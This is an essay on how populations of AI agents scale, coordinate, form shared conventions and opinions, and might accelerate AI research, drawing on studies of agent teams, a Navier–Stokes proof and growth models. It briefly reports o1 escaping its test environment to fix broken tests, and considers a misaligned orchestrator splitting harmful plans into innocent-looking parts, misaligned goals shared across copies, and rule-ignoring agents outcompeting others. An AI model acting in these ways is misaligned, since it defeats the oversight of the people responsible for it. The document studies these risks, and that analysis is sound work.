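In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT (2025) tested whether AI agents gain from working together. They compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models. In the first kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the second, an orchestrator directed the other agents. In the third, all the agents debated with one another, and the fourth combined an orchestrator with some direct discussion between agents. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same total number of reasoning steps, so a team couldn't outperform a single agent just by doing more work.

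| Task | Single agent's score | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Running a computer by text commands | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

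*Changes are relative to the single agent's score. For example, the best financial team scored 63.1%.*

Averaged over all tasks and arrangements, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results differed greatly between financial analysis and planning. The financial tasks resembled the report in the patchwork example. One agent could study regulation and news while a second read company filings and a third assessed the effect on the business, and an orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to research these subjects one after another and covered less material.

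The planning tasks did not divide up this way. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A team of three had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although neither job needed its own agent. Only the third agent did necessary work, and messages between the three used up steps that the single agent could spend on reasoning.

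Kim and colleagues attribute this to the information that team members lose when they compress what they know into messages, whereas a single agent keeps everything it has learned in one memory. The loss is worth accepting when the parts of a task are separate. They also found that teams generally stopped helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This is only a rough rule, since teams gained a little on office tasks, where single agents scored well above 45%.

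In the study, teams without any communication amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams with an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in failed tasks. The share of tasks that teams failed was typically only 1.1 to 1.3 times the share for single agents.

The teams had at most four agents, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks for each combination. The results are good evidence that the structure of a task matters, but weak evidence about populations of thousands of agents. Because the budgets were equal, the experiments tested whether a team makes better use of the same resources, but a company with plenty of computers may want to use more of them.

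Teams are one way to do that. A model can handle only so much text at once before it loses track, and Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* explains that dividing a task among several agents gets around this limit. Anthropic's system for research with multiple agents uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent does. (Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.)

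Teams of AI agents eventually become less efficient as they grow. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which teams of different sizes developed applications. The number of tokens used per agent fell as teams grew to around eight agents. Beyond that size, both tokens per agent and total tokens rose.

Some tasks also limit how much time a team can save. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) models a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only when certain earlier steps are complete, with a coordinator assigning agents to the steps that are ready. If a task has 1,000 equally long steps and its longest chain of dependent steps has 50, even a million agents will need at least as long as 50 steps take, so they can finish at most 20 times faster than one agent.

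### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026, 10,000 agents directed by mathematicians at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). This is the most impressive achievement of a large group of agents so far. The agents proved that a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can break down, which settled a question about 90 years old (OpenAI, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026).

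The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, according to an OpenAI statement that Willison (2026) quotes. Translating it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, took another 17 hours. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens while working on this problem. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second, a single agent would need about 41 years to write that much.

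Mathematics suits a large group of agents because they can try many approaches at once and prove smaller results separately, and Lean can check the final proof. The agents could also share partial results, as in the example with three steps. Judging by the number of messages, they seem to have done more than make 10,000 separate attempts.

It is harder to tell how much the size of the group contributed. OpenAI was using an unreleased model, and cited the model's "step change in performance" as one reason for starting the project. So the agents were both better and more numerous than in earlier attempts. To separate the two effects, someone would have to give the problem to a few copies of the new model for a long time, and to 10,000 copies of an older one. OpenAI doesn't describe such a comparison.

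The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had meanwhile worked on related problems for almost a year, with much help from AI, and made a breakthrough in August. OpenAI began its project after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, and later realised that the rumours were about this work. It denies having seen the work but could not rule out that data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Even on OpenAI's account, the agents started with a reason to think the problem could be solved, which may have made the effort seem worthwhile.

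OpenAI had also tried its model on every other open Millennium problem and a few more problems. It used about 300 billion tokens in total, fewer than half of them on Navier–Stokes. In its September announcement, OpenAI reported solving only one Millennium problem, Navier–Stokes. We would expect this result if the agents had some chance of solving Navier–Stokes and very little chance of solving the others, though they may not have tried equally hard on each.

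### Speed and ability

Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that large groups of agents mostly save time. More agents clearly help solve problems faster, but Naam finds that the gains in solving harder problems diminish very quickly in experiments and may stop altogether. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion often assume much larger gains, and the gap between the assumed and measured gains grows to several orders of magnitude if one extrapolates both to a billion agents. Naam therefore doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

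Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports a more moderate estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord. A group of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to perform equally well. Each of the four therefore produced half as many tokens as the single agent, so working in parallel they could in theory finish in half the time. More generally, Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents improves performance as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens.

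If that ratio continued to hold, using 10,000 agents would be equivalent to giving one agent between 81 and 625 times as many tokens (3⁴ to 5⁴). This is a large increase, though far less than 10,000 times. It may not make the agent much better at hard problems, because extra thinking time also has diminishing returns. This helps to reconcile Ord's figures with Naam's pessimism.

Naam's case depends on extrapolating very far from small experiments, and Naam acknowledges having less data than one would like. Better orchestration could change the curves. Noah Smith, the economist whose blog published the essay, also wonders how much the argument matters while the underlying models are improving so steadily.

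Speed and ability are harder to separate in practice. An answer that would take one agent 41 years is useless to anyone who needs it this year. When two sides are competing, as in finding and repairing a security flaw, the faster one may win even if the slower one would eventually have found the same answer.

### Kasparov against the World

Chess offers a rare direct contest between one better mind and many others. In 1999, Garry Kasparov, the world's best player, won a single game against thousands of people, even though they discussed their moves in an online forum and had four chess masters to lead them.

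In his reply to Chollet, which MIRI published, Yudkowsky infers from the chess game Kasparov versus the World that human minds often combine badly. The World team had thousands of times as much brain matter as Kasparov, but Kasparov, who was somewhat more talented and practised than its members, still won. Yudkowsky thinks the main obstacle was probably speech, which carries too little information to join many brains into one effective thinker.

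If so, the game is weak evidence about AI systems, because agents can exchange far more information than people in a forum, and copies of one model already share most of what they know. Chess was also a difficult test for a collective, because each move depends on the previous ones and nobody can be sure a move is good until much later. The Minecraft planning tasks were similarly sequential, and teams of AI agents did badly at those too.

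Yudkowsky has a stronger example in the program AlphaGo Zero. People had built up their knowledge of Go over generations, through games and books. AlphaGo Zero learned from scratch by playing against itself, and after three days it played far better than any human. At Go, a better mind overtook what a civilization had learned. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise millions of times without waiting for the outside world.

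### How far numbers can replace ability

A group of AI systems can do the work of a more capable one when the task divides into parts, the group can check results along the way, and at least some members have a chance of getting each part right. Searching for security flaws meets all three conditions. Agents can examine different parts of a program at the same time and test an attack by running it. A long negotiation or a military campaign mostly does not meet them, because each decision depends on what the other side has just done, and a plan is hard to test without carrying it out. A group of specialised systems could therefore match a superintelligence at some of the tasks that bring power and fall well short of it at others.

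Improving the model raises a group's chance of success as much as adding agents does, and sometimes more. In the illustration above, 10,000 agents that each have a one-in-a-million chance of success have a 1% chance as a group. A developer could raise this to almost 100% by running 1,000 times as many agents, or by training a model that is 1,000 times as likely to succeed. If the old model has no chance at all, only a better model will help. Developers are both adding agents and improving models, and when they replace a model, every new copy has the improved abilities. So the members of an AI population will not necessarily stay near human level, even if none of them is a superintelligence at first.

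## Whether a group of AI systems can have goals of its own

In the classic argument, a single superintelligence is dangerous because it uses its abilities to pursue a goal that nobody intended. Even if a population of AI systems could do everything a superintelligence could, it might have no such goal, and the main danger would then come from the people who used it.

### Drexler's case for services without agency

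Drexler argues that agency is optional for AI. He thinks people expect intelligent machines to have lasting goals because the only high-level intelligence they know evolved in living things, which have to keep themselves alive. An engineered system has no such need. A translation service can start when a text arrives, translate it well and stop, without any plans for the next day.

Drexler's services perform tasks that are limited in space, time, scope and resources. If developers also deduct points for computing time and side effects, improving a system makes it narrower. Drexler compares this to vehicles, since neither a race car nor a bus can do the other's job well. If the factory AI in Bostrom's paperclip example had a deadline and lost points for every extra machine, recounting the paperclips would lower its score.

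Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also helps Drexler's case, because it allows a superhuman system to have the goal of translating one page by noon.

Drexler argues that even a highly rational system need not try to maximise anything in the world at large. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, which gives each outcome a number. In his view, a system that acts only once meets these conditions trivially, because it cannot make inconsistent choices, and its utility function need not cover anything beyond its task.

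Drexler also argues that a group of rational agents need not behave like one larger rational agent, because there is no standard way to combine their utility functions. In a classic voting puzzle, three agents rank plans X, Y and Z. The first prefers X to Y to Z, the second Y to Z to X, and the third Z to X to Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can describe the group's choices.

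None of this rules out agency, and Drexler accepts that competition could produce agents unintentionally, as evolution once did.

### Why tools become agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete bounded tools. A tool AI gives a person information to act on, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route, while an agent AI acts by itself.

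Gwern's first argument is economic. If people account for a share *h* of the time a process takes, and AI does the rest *s* times faster than before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

Gwern gives the example of a trading program whose human overseer causes half the delay in each decision. Making the program 10 times faster speeds up trading by a factor of 1.8, and even an infinitely fast program could only double the speed. A competitor that removes the overseer has no such limit. People may also stop being useful for checking a program's decisions. In chess tournaments that allowed computer help, players from about 2007 increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, including slips of the mouse.

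Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system can learn more efficiently if it can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiments to run. An agent can also do a tool's job by giving advice, so in principle it should never do worse. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might itself recommend being turned into an agent. Someone might ask it for the best plan for using all their resources, which include the AI, and the best plan may be to let it act.

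Language models fit the economic argument better than the one about intelligence. They gained much of their ability by learning to predict a fixed body of text, which involves no action in the world. But companies turned them into agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says they did so because it makes business sense and users want it. The same page argues that training AI to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. It cites OpenAI's model o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests while still working on its assigned task.

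Drexler revisited his argument after GPT-4's release. He still knew of no persuasive argument for building a single powerful agent instead of a team of task-focused ones, but he thought people would probably build powerful single agents anyway. He also found language models far from reassuring. He thought they lack goals of their own but can play an agent that has them, even one that plans to conquer the world. So whether a model behaves as a service or as an agent may depend on what its users ask for. Drexler was right that AI systems need not be agents, but that gives little protection if customers will pay for agents.

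### When a group counts as one agent

A group of agents is not necessarily an agent itself. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List says that an agent, whether a person, a robot or an organisation, must have some representation of how things are, have goals, and be able to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals. Companies, courts and states can meet these conditions, but pedestrians who happen to be on the same street do not. List also excludes workers on strike because, although they cooperate and may share an intention, they still make their decisions as individuals.

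The four-agent team that wrote a financial report would probably qualify while it was working. Its orchestrator kept track of what the others had found, had a goal from the user, and could direct the others to act. Thousands of shopping agents that bargain for different customers would look more like the pedestrians.

List also draws on a test by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which something counts as an agent if people can predict what it will do by assuming that it has beliefs and goals. A volcano fails the test because people predict it better by treating it as a physical process. Economists predict what companies will do by assuming that companies want profits, and this often works even when the managers disagree.

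In *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), List says that groups such as the Roman Catholic Church were arguably the first artificial agents, so societies have long experience of them. When a company causes harm and no employee is to blame, a court can still make the company pay. It is less clear how a court would penalise a group of AI systems. According to *Hierarchical Agency*, AI alignment is missing a theory of agents composed of other agents.

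### How a group can decide what its members reject

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit developed a theory of group agents. Their main reason for taking such agents seriously is a puzzle about voting, which Pettit (2003) calls the discursive dilemma in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*. The puzzle began as a problem about courts with several judges.

Suppose three AI agents look after a company's computers. They may shut down a server only if doing so is both authorised and useful.

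| | Authorised? | Useful? | Shut it down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the agents vote directly on whether to shut down the server, they leave it running by two votes to one. If they vote separately on whether shutting it down is authorised and whether it is useful, a majority agrees with each, so under the rule they shut it down. The same agents, with the same opinions, reach opposite decisions depending on how they vote.

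With a third condition, the group can even do something that every member opposes. Suppose the action must also be reversible, and each of the three agents thinks a different condition is not met. All three would refuse to act, but each condition still has two votes out of three, so a group that takes a majority vote on each condition would go ahead. In Pettit's own example, which has the same structure, employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure.

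This conflict can become more likely as groups grow. Suppose each agent has a 60% chance of accepting each of two conditions, independently of its other judgment and of the other agents, and supports the action only if it accepts both. In a group of three, a majority accepts each condition but a majority opposes the action about 12% of the time. In a group of 1,000, about 600 agents accept each condition but only about 360 accept both, so the conflict is almost certain. Copies of one model would not judge independently, which could make the conflict much rarer.

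Pettit points out that voting on the action, though it seems safer, can leave a group with inconsistent views. The group above would hold that the shutdown is authorised and useful and that it should do whatever is authorised and useful, but also that it should not shut down the server. Groups that have to justify themselves over time therefore tend to reason from what they have already decided. AI agents could do this without planning to. If one majority recorded on Monday that an action was authorised, and a different majority recorded on Tuesday that it was useful, an agent that read the shared log on Wednesday would conclude that it should act.

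Pettit concludes that some groups have minds of their own. Other philosophers object that the members' votes and the voting rule fully explain what the group does. This disagreement matters less for safety than the fact that someone could test each of the three agents, find that most would refuse, and still be surprised when the group acted. To have a goal of its own, though, a group would also have to keep working towards the same end through many different decisions.

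### A hundred agents or a single agency

Yudkowsky wrote in his reply to Chollet, which MIRI published, that it "matters little" whether one imagines a hundred agents or a single agency, as long as the whole seems from outside to pursue goals coherently. Dennett's test supports this. If a group reliably acts to gain money and avoid interference, the fact that its members are separate programs does not make its victims any better off.

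Drexler objects that a group of agents is structurally different from a single mind, because a person can question one agent and then ask its competitor. His objection is compatible with Yudkowsky's point about the harm a coherent group can do, since it concerns what people can do to break up that coherence. How easily they could do so depends on where the coherence comes from.

A group's shared goal may come from an orchestrator. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem worked towards one goal because OpenAI set it for them. Orchestrators routinely pass goals to other agents through instructions, so a misaligned orchestrator could divide a harmful plan into parts that each look innocent to the agent receiving them. But stopping the orchestrator would probably leave the other agents without a plan.

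Coherence can also come from shared training. Copies of one model tend to react in the same way to the same situation, even if they never communicate. If training gave the model a misaligned goal, every copy would have it, and blocking messages between the copies would not help. (Whether systems pass such goals on to the successors they train is a separate question.)

Markets are a third source. If companies keep the agents that make the most money and replace the others, the population will come to act as though it wanted money and customers, even if no agent was designed to seek them. Drexler calls such tendencies tropisms, like a plant's growth towards light, and distinguishes them from a will. They are hard to remove by correcting individual agents, because the market keeps selecting for them.

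Other conditions make a group less coherent. Agents with different owners may have opposing instructions, and developers can have some agents check the work of others for mistakes. Agents that keep no memory between tasks have difficulty making lasting agreements. Drexler notes that a service cannot negotiate at all if it always gives the same output for the same input. Developers control many of these conditions, but AI systems might still cooperate against people despite them.

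### Conventions that no member started with

Experiments with language models show that groups can develop shared tendencies without an orchestrator. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes experiments in which groups of 24 copies of one model played a naming game. In each round, two agents chosen at random each picked a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each agent had a record of its last five rounds, but its instructions did not mention a wider group. The groups still settled on a single letter with all four models tested.

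Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no detectable preference. With only Q and M on the list, new agents running Meta's Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time, which is close enough to half to be chance. By the third game the figure was about 56%, because the agents reacted differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M picked M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, it picked Q only 45.1% of the time. Differences like this built up until groups tended to agree on M, a bias that asking new agents to choose a letter would not have revealed.

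The researchers also added agents that always used the losing letter, to find out how many it would take to change an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2% of the group with one model (a single agent in a group of 48) to 67% with another. With a third model, groups abandoned the weaker letter without any added agents. A similar experiment with people had found a threshold of about 25%.

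Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied much larger groups. They measured how a model responds to every possible short history of the game, then simulated the agents from these responses. The agents chose between two words, such as "her" and "his". Groups settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two, although the individual agents had nearly identical preferences.

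Group size could change the result. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". Larger groups were also more predictable. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 100% as the groups grew. The size at which every group settled on the same word ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A developer who tested a group of 20 agents might therefore learn little about how 10,000 would behave.

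### Opinions that outlast their cause

Choosing a letter or a word has no consequences in these games. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied opinions, which are closer to values, in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They put 50 copies of a model in a group, showed one agent at a time the current opinions of all the others, and asked it which of two opinions it supported. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds.

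Let *m* be the share of the group that supports the first opinion minus the share that supports the second. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance that an agent supported the first opinion closely followed

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1},

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number *β* measures how strongly the agents follow the majority, and *h* measures how much they favour the first opinion. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, whose atoms tend to line up with their neighbours.

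A group can get stuck with an opinion that its members would not favour if the group were evenly divided. As an invented example, suppose that *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, each agent supports the first opinion 60% of the time, so the group drifts towards it. But if only 10% of the group supports the first opinion, an agent that chooses again will support it only 6% of the time, so support falls further and the group stays with the other opinion. If *h* is 0.3 instead, the agent will support the first opinion 12% of the time. This is more than the current 10%, so support grows and the group recovers.

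When the agents ran Google's Gemma 3, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where groups can get stuck, compared with about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. The researchers then added agents that never changed their opinion. In one test, 35 of these agents joined a group of 50 that favoured classifying people by the gender they identify with. The group switched to favouring classification by biological sex, and did not switch back when the 35 left. On whether to support renewable energy or fossil fuels, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

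De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it holds the opposite of the opinion it would normally reach, whether or not that opinion is harmful. Thirty-five newcomers in a group of 50 are also not a small minority. And an agent that states an opinion has not adopted a goal, which would have to guide its actions over many steps. So the experiment is only indirect evidence that goals could spread between agents in the same way. But it shows that removing the agents that caused a problem may not solve it, because the remaining agents can maintain the new opinion in each other.

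### Unruly swarms

Agents outside the laboratory have also begun to behave unexpectedly in groups. Wright (2026), in *Why ‘AI swarms’ have some experts calling for stricter regulation*, reports that AI agents are getting better at working together and acting outside their instructions more often. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, use "unruly swarms" to mean populations whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody could predict by aligning each agent separately.

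Bariach and Law give the example of a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while ten carry on and return with a full catch. The next time, fewer captains may turn back. Fishing fleets have harbourmasters, fines and reputations to discourage this, but AI agents so far have few equivalents. Bariach and Law think there will always be some agents that do not respect human values, and that these may have an advantage over agents that do. They still consider it essential to align individual agents, but want equal investment in the rules and incentives that govern how agents interact.

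The larger the advantage, the faster the problem grows. Suppose that 10% of agents ignore some restriction, and that their numbers grow 20% faster each month than those of the agents that respect it, because they earn more for their owners. They would make up about half the population after 12 months and 90% after 24. No agent would have to change its goals, since owners would run more copies of the profitable ones. If fines cancelled out the advantage, the share would stay at 10%.

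This makes the argument about markets more specific, and it doesn't require a group to become a single agent. But it assumes that following the restriction puts an agent at a disadvantage and that nobody enforces the restriction. Where customers prefer agents that keep to the rules, selection would favor those agents.

Andrea Baronchelli, who worked on both naming-game studies, expects enforcement to be uneven. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) contrasts a swarm that organised itself inside a test environment, where every agent had the same owner, with a future in which agents with different owners interact constantly. He thinks a few large platforms will probably govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. Each platform's agents might then act much like a single agent, and competition might reward the platform that accepted the fewest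 limits.

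## How fast one mind or many researchers can build better AI

Developers regularly replace their AI models with better ones, so the danger from a population of AI systems depends partly on how fast its members improve. I. J. Good expected improvement to become explosive once machines could design better machines. François Chollet objected that a whole civilization designs machines, and that civilizations improve at a steady pace.

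### Chollet's argument from civilization

No human brain has ever designed an intelligence greater than itself. Chollet wrote in 2017 that if superhuman AI arrives, countless people will have created it over a long time, with the help of books, computers, mathematics and the internet. In a passage that MIRI reprints, he asks whether such AIs could develop AI greater than themselves and answers, "No, no more than any of us can." He expects them to contribute to civilization, which would use them to build the next AIs.

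Chollet adds that this loop has been running for a long time without an explosion. Better manufacturing robots already help to make better manufacturing robots. Science, which he considers perhaps the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI, has in his view progressed at a roughly constant pace. He thinks physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as in the previous 50 years, and that mathematics in 2017 was moving little faster than in 1920. (AI proofs such as the one for the Navier–Stokes problem have since made the second example look dated.)

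One reason Chollet gives is that scientists need longer training and work in narrower fields as knowledge grows. Another, which he gave in a podcast interview, is that although people can speed up any kind of problem-solving, when one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck.

### Which of Yudkowsky's replies succeed

Yudkowsky answers that Chollet's conclusion needs the extra premise that no single agent can get much further on a problem than civilization has. Chess computers and AlphaGo Zero show that this premise is false as a general rule. But designing AI may not resemble Go, because testing a new way to train a large model can take weeks and a great many chips.

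Yudkowsky also argues that we can infer little about AI from the limits of human brains. An AI could be larger and faster than a brain and exchange information directly with its own software tools. It could also copy what it knew, so it would not have to start from scratch with each generation as people do. Copying answers Chollet's point about ever longer training, but it helps a population of AI systems as much as a single one.

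Chollet claimed that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines researchers who think 1,000 times faster but can experiment only on computers. He guesses that AI progress might then be only 50 times faster, because the researchers would have to wait for their experiments. Chollet's claim would require almost no gain from the faster thinking, which is very hard to believe.

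Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet about economic growth only partly succeeds. Chollet wrote that self-improving systems cannot achieve exponential progress in practice. Yudkowsky points to world GDP, which has grown exponentially because people kept finding ways around bottlenecks. That refutes the claim as Chollet stated it. But Good's argument for an intelligence explosion needs the growth rate itself to keep rising, and an economy that grows by 3% every year has a constant growth rate.

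Yudkowsky is least convincing on the pace of science. He broadly agrees that science has progressed linearly in recent times and mostly blames human bureaucracies, which he thinks a unified agent would avoid. He also accepts that physics may be running out of discoveries. If the easy discoveries came first, a unified agent would also find the remaining ones harder.

Yudkowsky says he is testing Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion. His replies show that Chollet has not ruled one out. Whether one would happen depends on how much research effort each further improvement takes.

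### A growth model for AI research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 paper by nine economists, goes through a series of simple models of AI speeding up AI research. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, two of the economists say they want to forecast how capable AI will become and whether progress will accelerate.

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work it can do on a given set of computers, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. A common version of the model is

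growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β),

where c is a constant. The number β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better. The number λ measures how much is lost when researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many, because some of them duplicate each other's work or cannot start until someone else has finished.

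With human researchers, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI instead does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, software that is twice as good does twice as much research. R is then proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ/β is greater than 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, each doubling of A takes longer than the last.

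Small differences in the ratio have large effects. The table gives an example where λ is 0.5 and the software takes one year to double in quality the first time.

| λ/β | Time for the second doubling | Time for the fifth | Time for the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 months | 6 months | 2.5 months |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 1/2 | 17 months | 4 years | 23 years |
| 1/3 | 2 years | 16 years | 512 years |

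The first row is an intelligence explosion, the second resembles Yudkowsky's example of world GDP, and the bottom row is Chollet's linear progress, in which quality rises by the same amount every year. So in this model, AI can improve itself without causing an intelligence explosion.

The formula also leaves out two facts that would change the result. Software cannot improve forever on the same computers, so even an explosion would eventually end, and the stock of computers is growing. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. The second and third would add computing power and make acceleration easier, but factories take much longer to build than software.

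### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

The model so far is the same whether one mind or a million do the research. The number of minds starts to matter when a developer decides how to use its computing power.

Suppose again that λ is 0.5, and that a developer has enough computers to run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher at human speed. Together they make √10,000 = 100 times as much progress as one copy at that speed. If the same computers could run 100 copies at 100 times human speed, the number of copies would multiply progress by √100 = 10 and their speed would multiply it by another 100, for a total of 1,000. One copy running at 10,000 times human speed would make 10,000 times as much progress. These figures are invented, but whenever λ is below 1, fewer and faster copies make more progress on the same computers. A fast researcher can learn from each result before choosing the next step,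 while researchers working in parallel have to choose before they see each other's results.

Whether better software is used to run more copies or faster ones can decide whether there is an explosion. If it is used to run more copies, progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β. If it is used to run the same copies faster, no effort is lost to working in parallel, so progress accelerates as long as β is below 1. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.75, the progress made by a growing population of AI researchers would gradually slow down, while the progress made by a single mind that kept getting faster would speed up. On this point, the classic argument is stronger than the argument about many systems.

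The fast copies' advantage depends on experiments keeping up with their thinking. Suppose a researcher at human speed thinks for one day and then waits one day for an experiment, and the developer can run 100 experiments at a time. A researcher who thinks 100 times faster still waits a full day for each experiment, so the cycle takes 1.01 days instead of two and is only about twice as fast. The 100 fast copies therefore make about 20 times the progress of one human-speed researcher, down from 1,000. The 10,000 slower copies would need to run 5,000 experiments at once to stay busy, but the 100 available are enough for only 200 of them. They make about 14 times (√200) the progress of one human-speed researcher, down from 100.

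Waiting for experiments cuts the advantage of speed from 10 times to less than 1.5 times. If it runs one experiment at a time, the single copy that thinks 10,000 times faster does worst, making only twice as much progress as a human-speed researcher. It would make more progress by running many experiments at once, but it would lose some of its advantage because it could no longer learn from each one before designing the next.

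Real laboratories might get around the limit by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate it for research labour and computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave divergent results, so the study did not establish whether extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power.

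### Estimates of the feedback loop

We can estimate λ/β from past growth. If research effort grows at a steady rate, the model implies that software quality eventually grows at λ/β times that rate, so we can divide the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of effort. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve by a factor of about 3 a year. If research effort had grown by a factor of 2.5 a year, the ratio would be log 3 / log 2.5, or about 1.2, and AI research could sustain an explosion. If effort had grown by a factor of 4, the ratio would be about 0.8, and it could not. These two growth factors for effort are invented, but they show how much the result depends on what one counts as effort. Including the computers used for experiments, rather than counting only people, gives a lower ratio as long as computing power is growing faster than the staff.

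In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson conclude from the evidence that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns once AI can do AI research by itself, a prospect they consider dangerous. They acknowledge that experiments and training runs take time. But better algorithms have made both more efficient in the past, so the same computers could run more of them over time. In the example above, the number of experiments the computers could run would then grow along with the number of researchers.

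A related paper by Davidson and Houlden bases its simulation on the same kind of growth model. Besides λ/β, the result depends on how much AI speeds up research when it first takes over the work, how much efficiency is lost when research is done in parallel, and how far software is from its limits.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Part of the evidence comes from OpenAI, where tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments rose only 1.6-fold. If that relationship held, each tenfold increase in tokens would go with about 25% more experiments.

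This is a sign of diminishing returns, but tokens and experiments are imperfect measures. Researchers use more tokens when tokens get cheaper, including on things that hardly matter. The number of experiments depends on how many computers are free, and a laboratory that chose its experiments better could progress faster without running many more. Naam accepts that the calculation could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

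The AI researcher Nathan Lambert similarly argues in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff. He still expected coding assistants to bring a year or more of rapid progress.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In September 2026, Naam wrote that there were still no signs of runaway acceleration. Two months later, METR published the most detailed outside study so far of whether AI is speeding up work at a leading laboratory.

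METR staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks.

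The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

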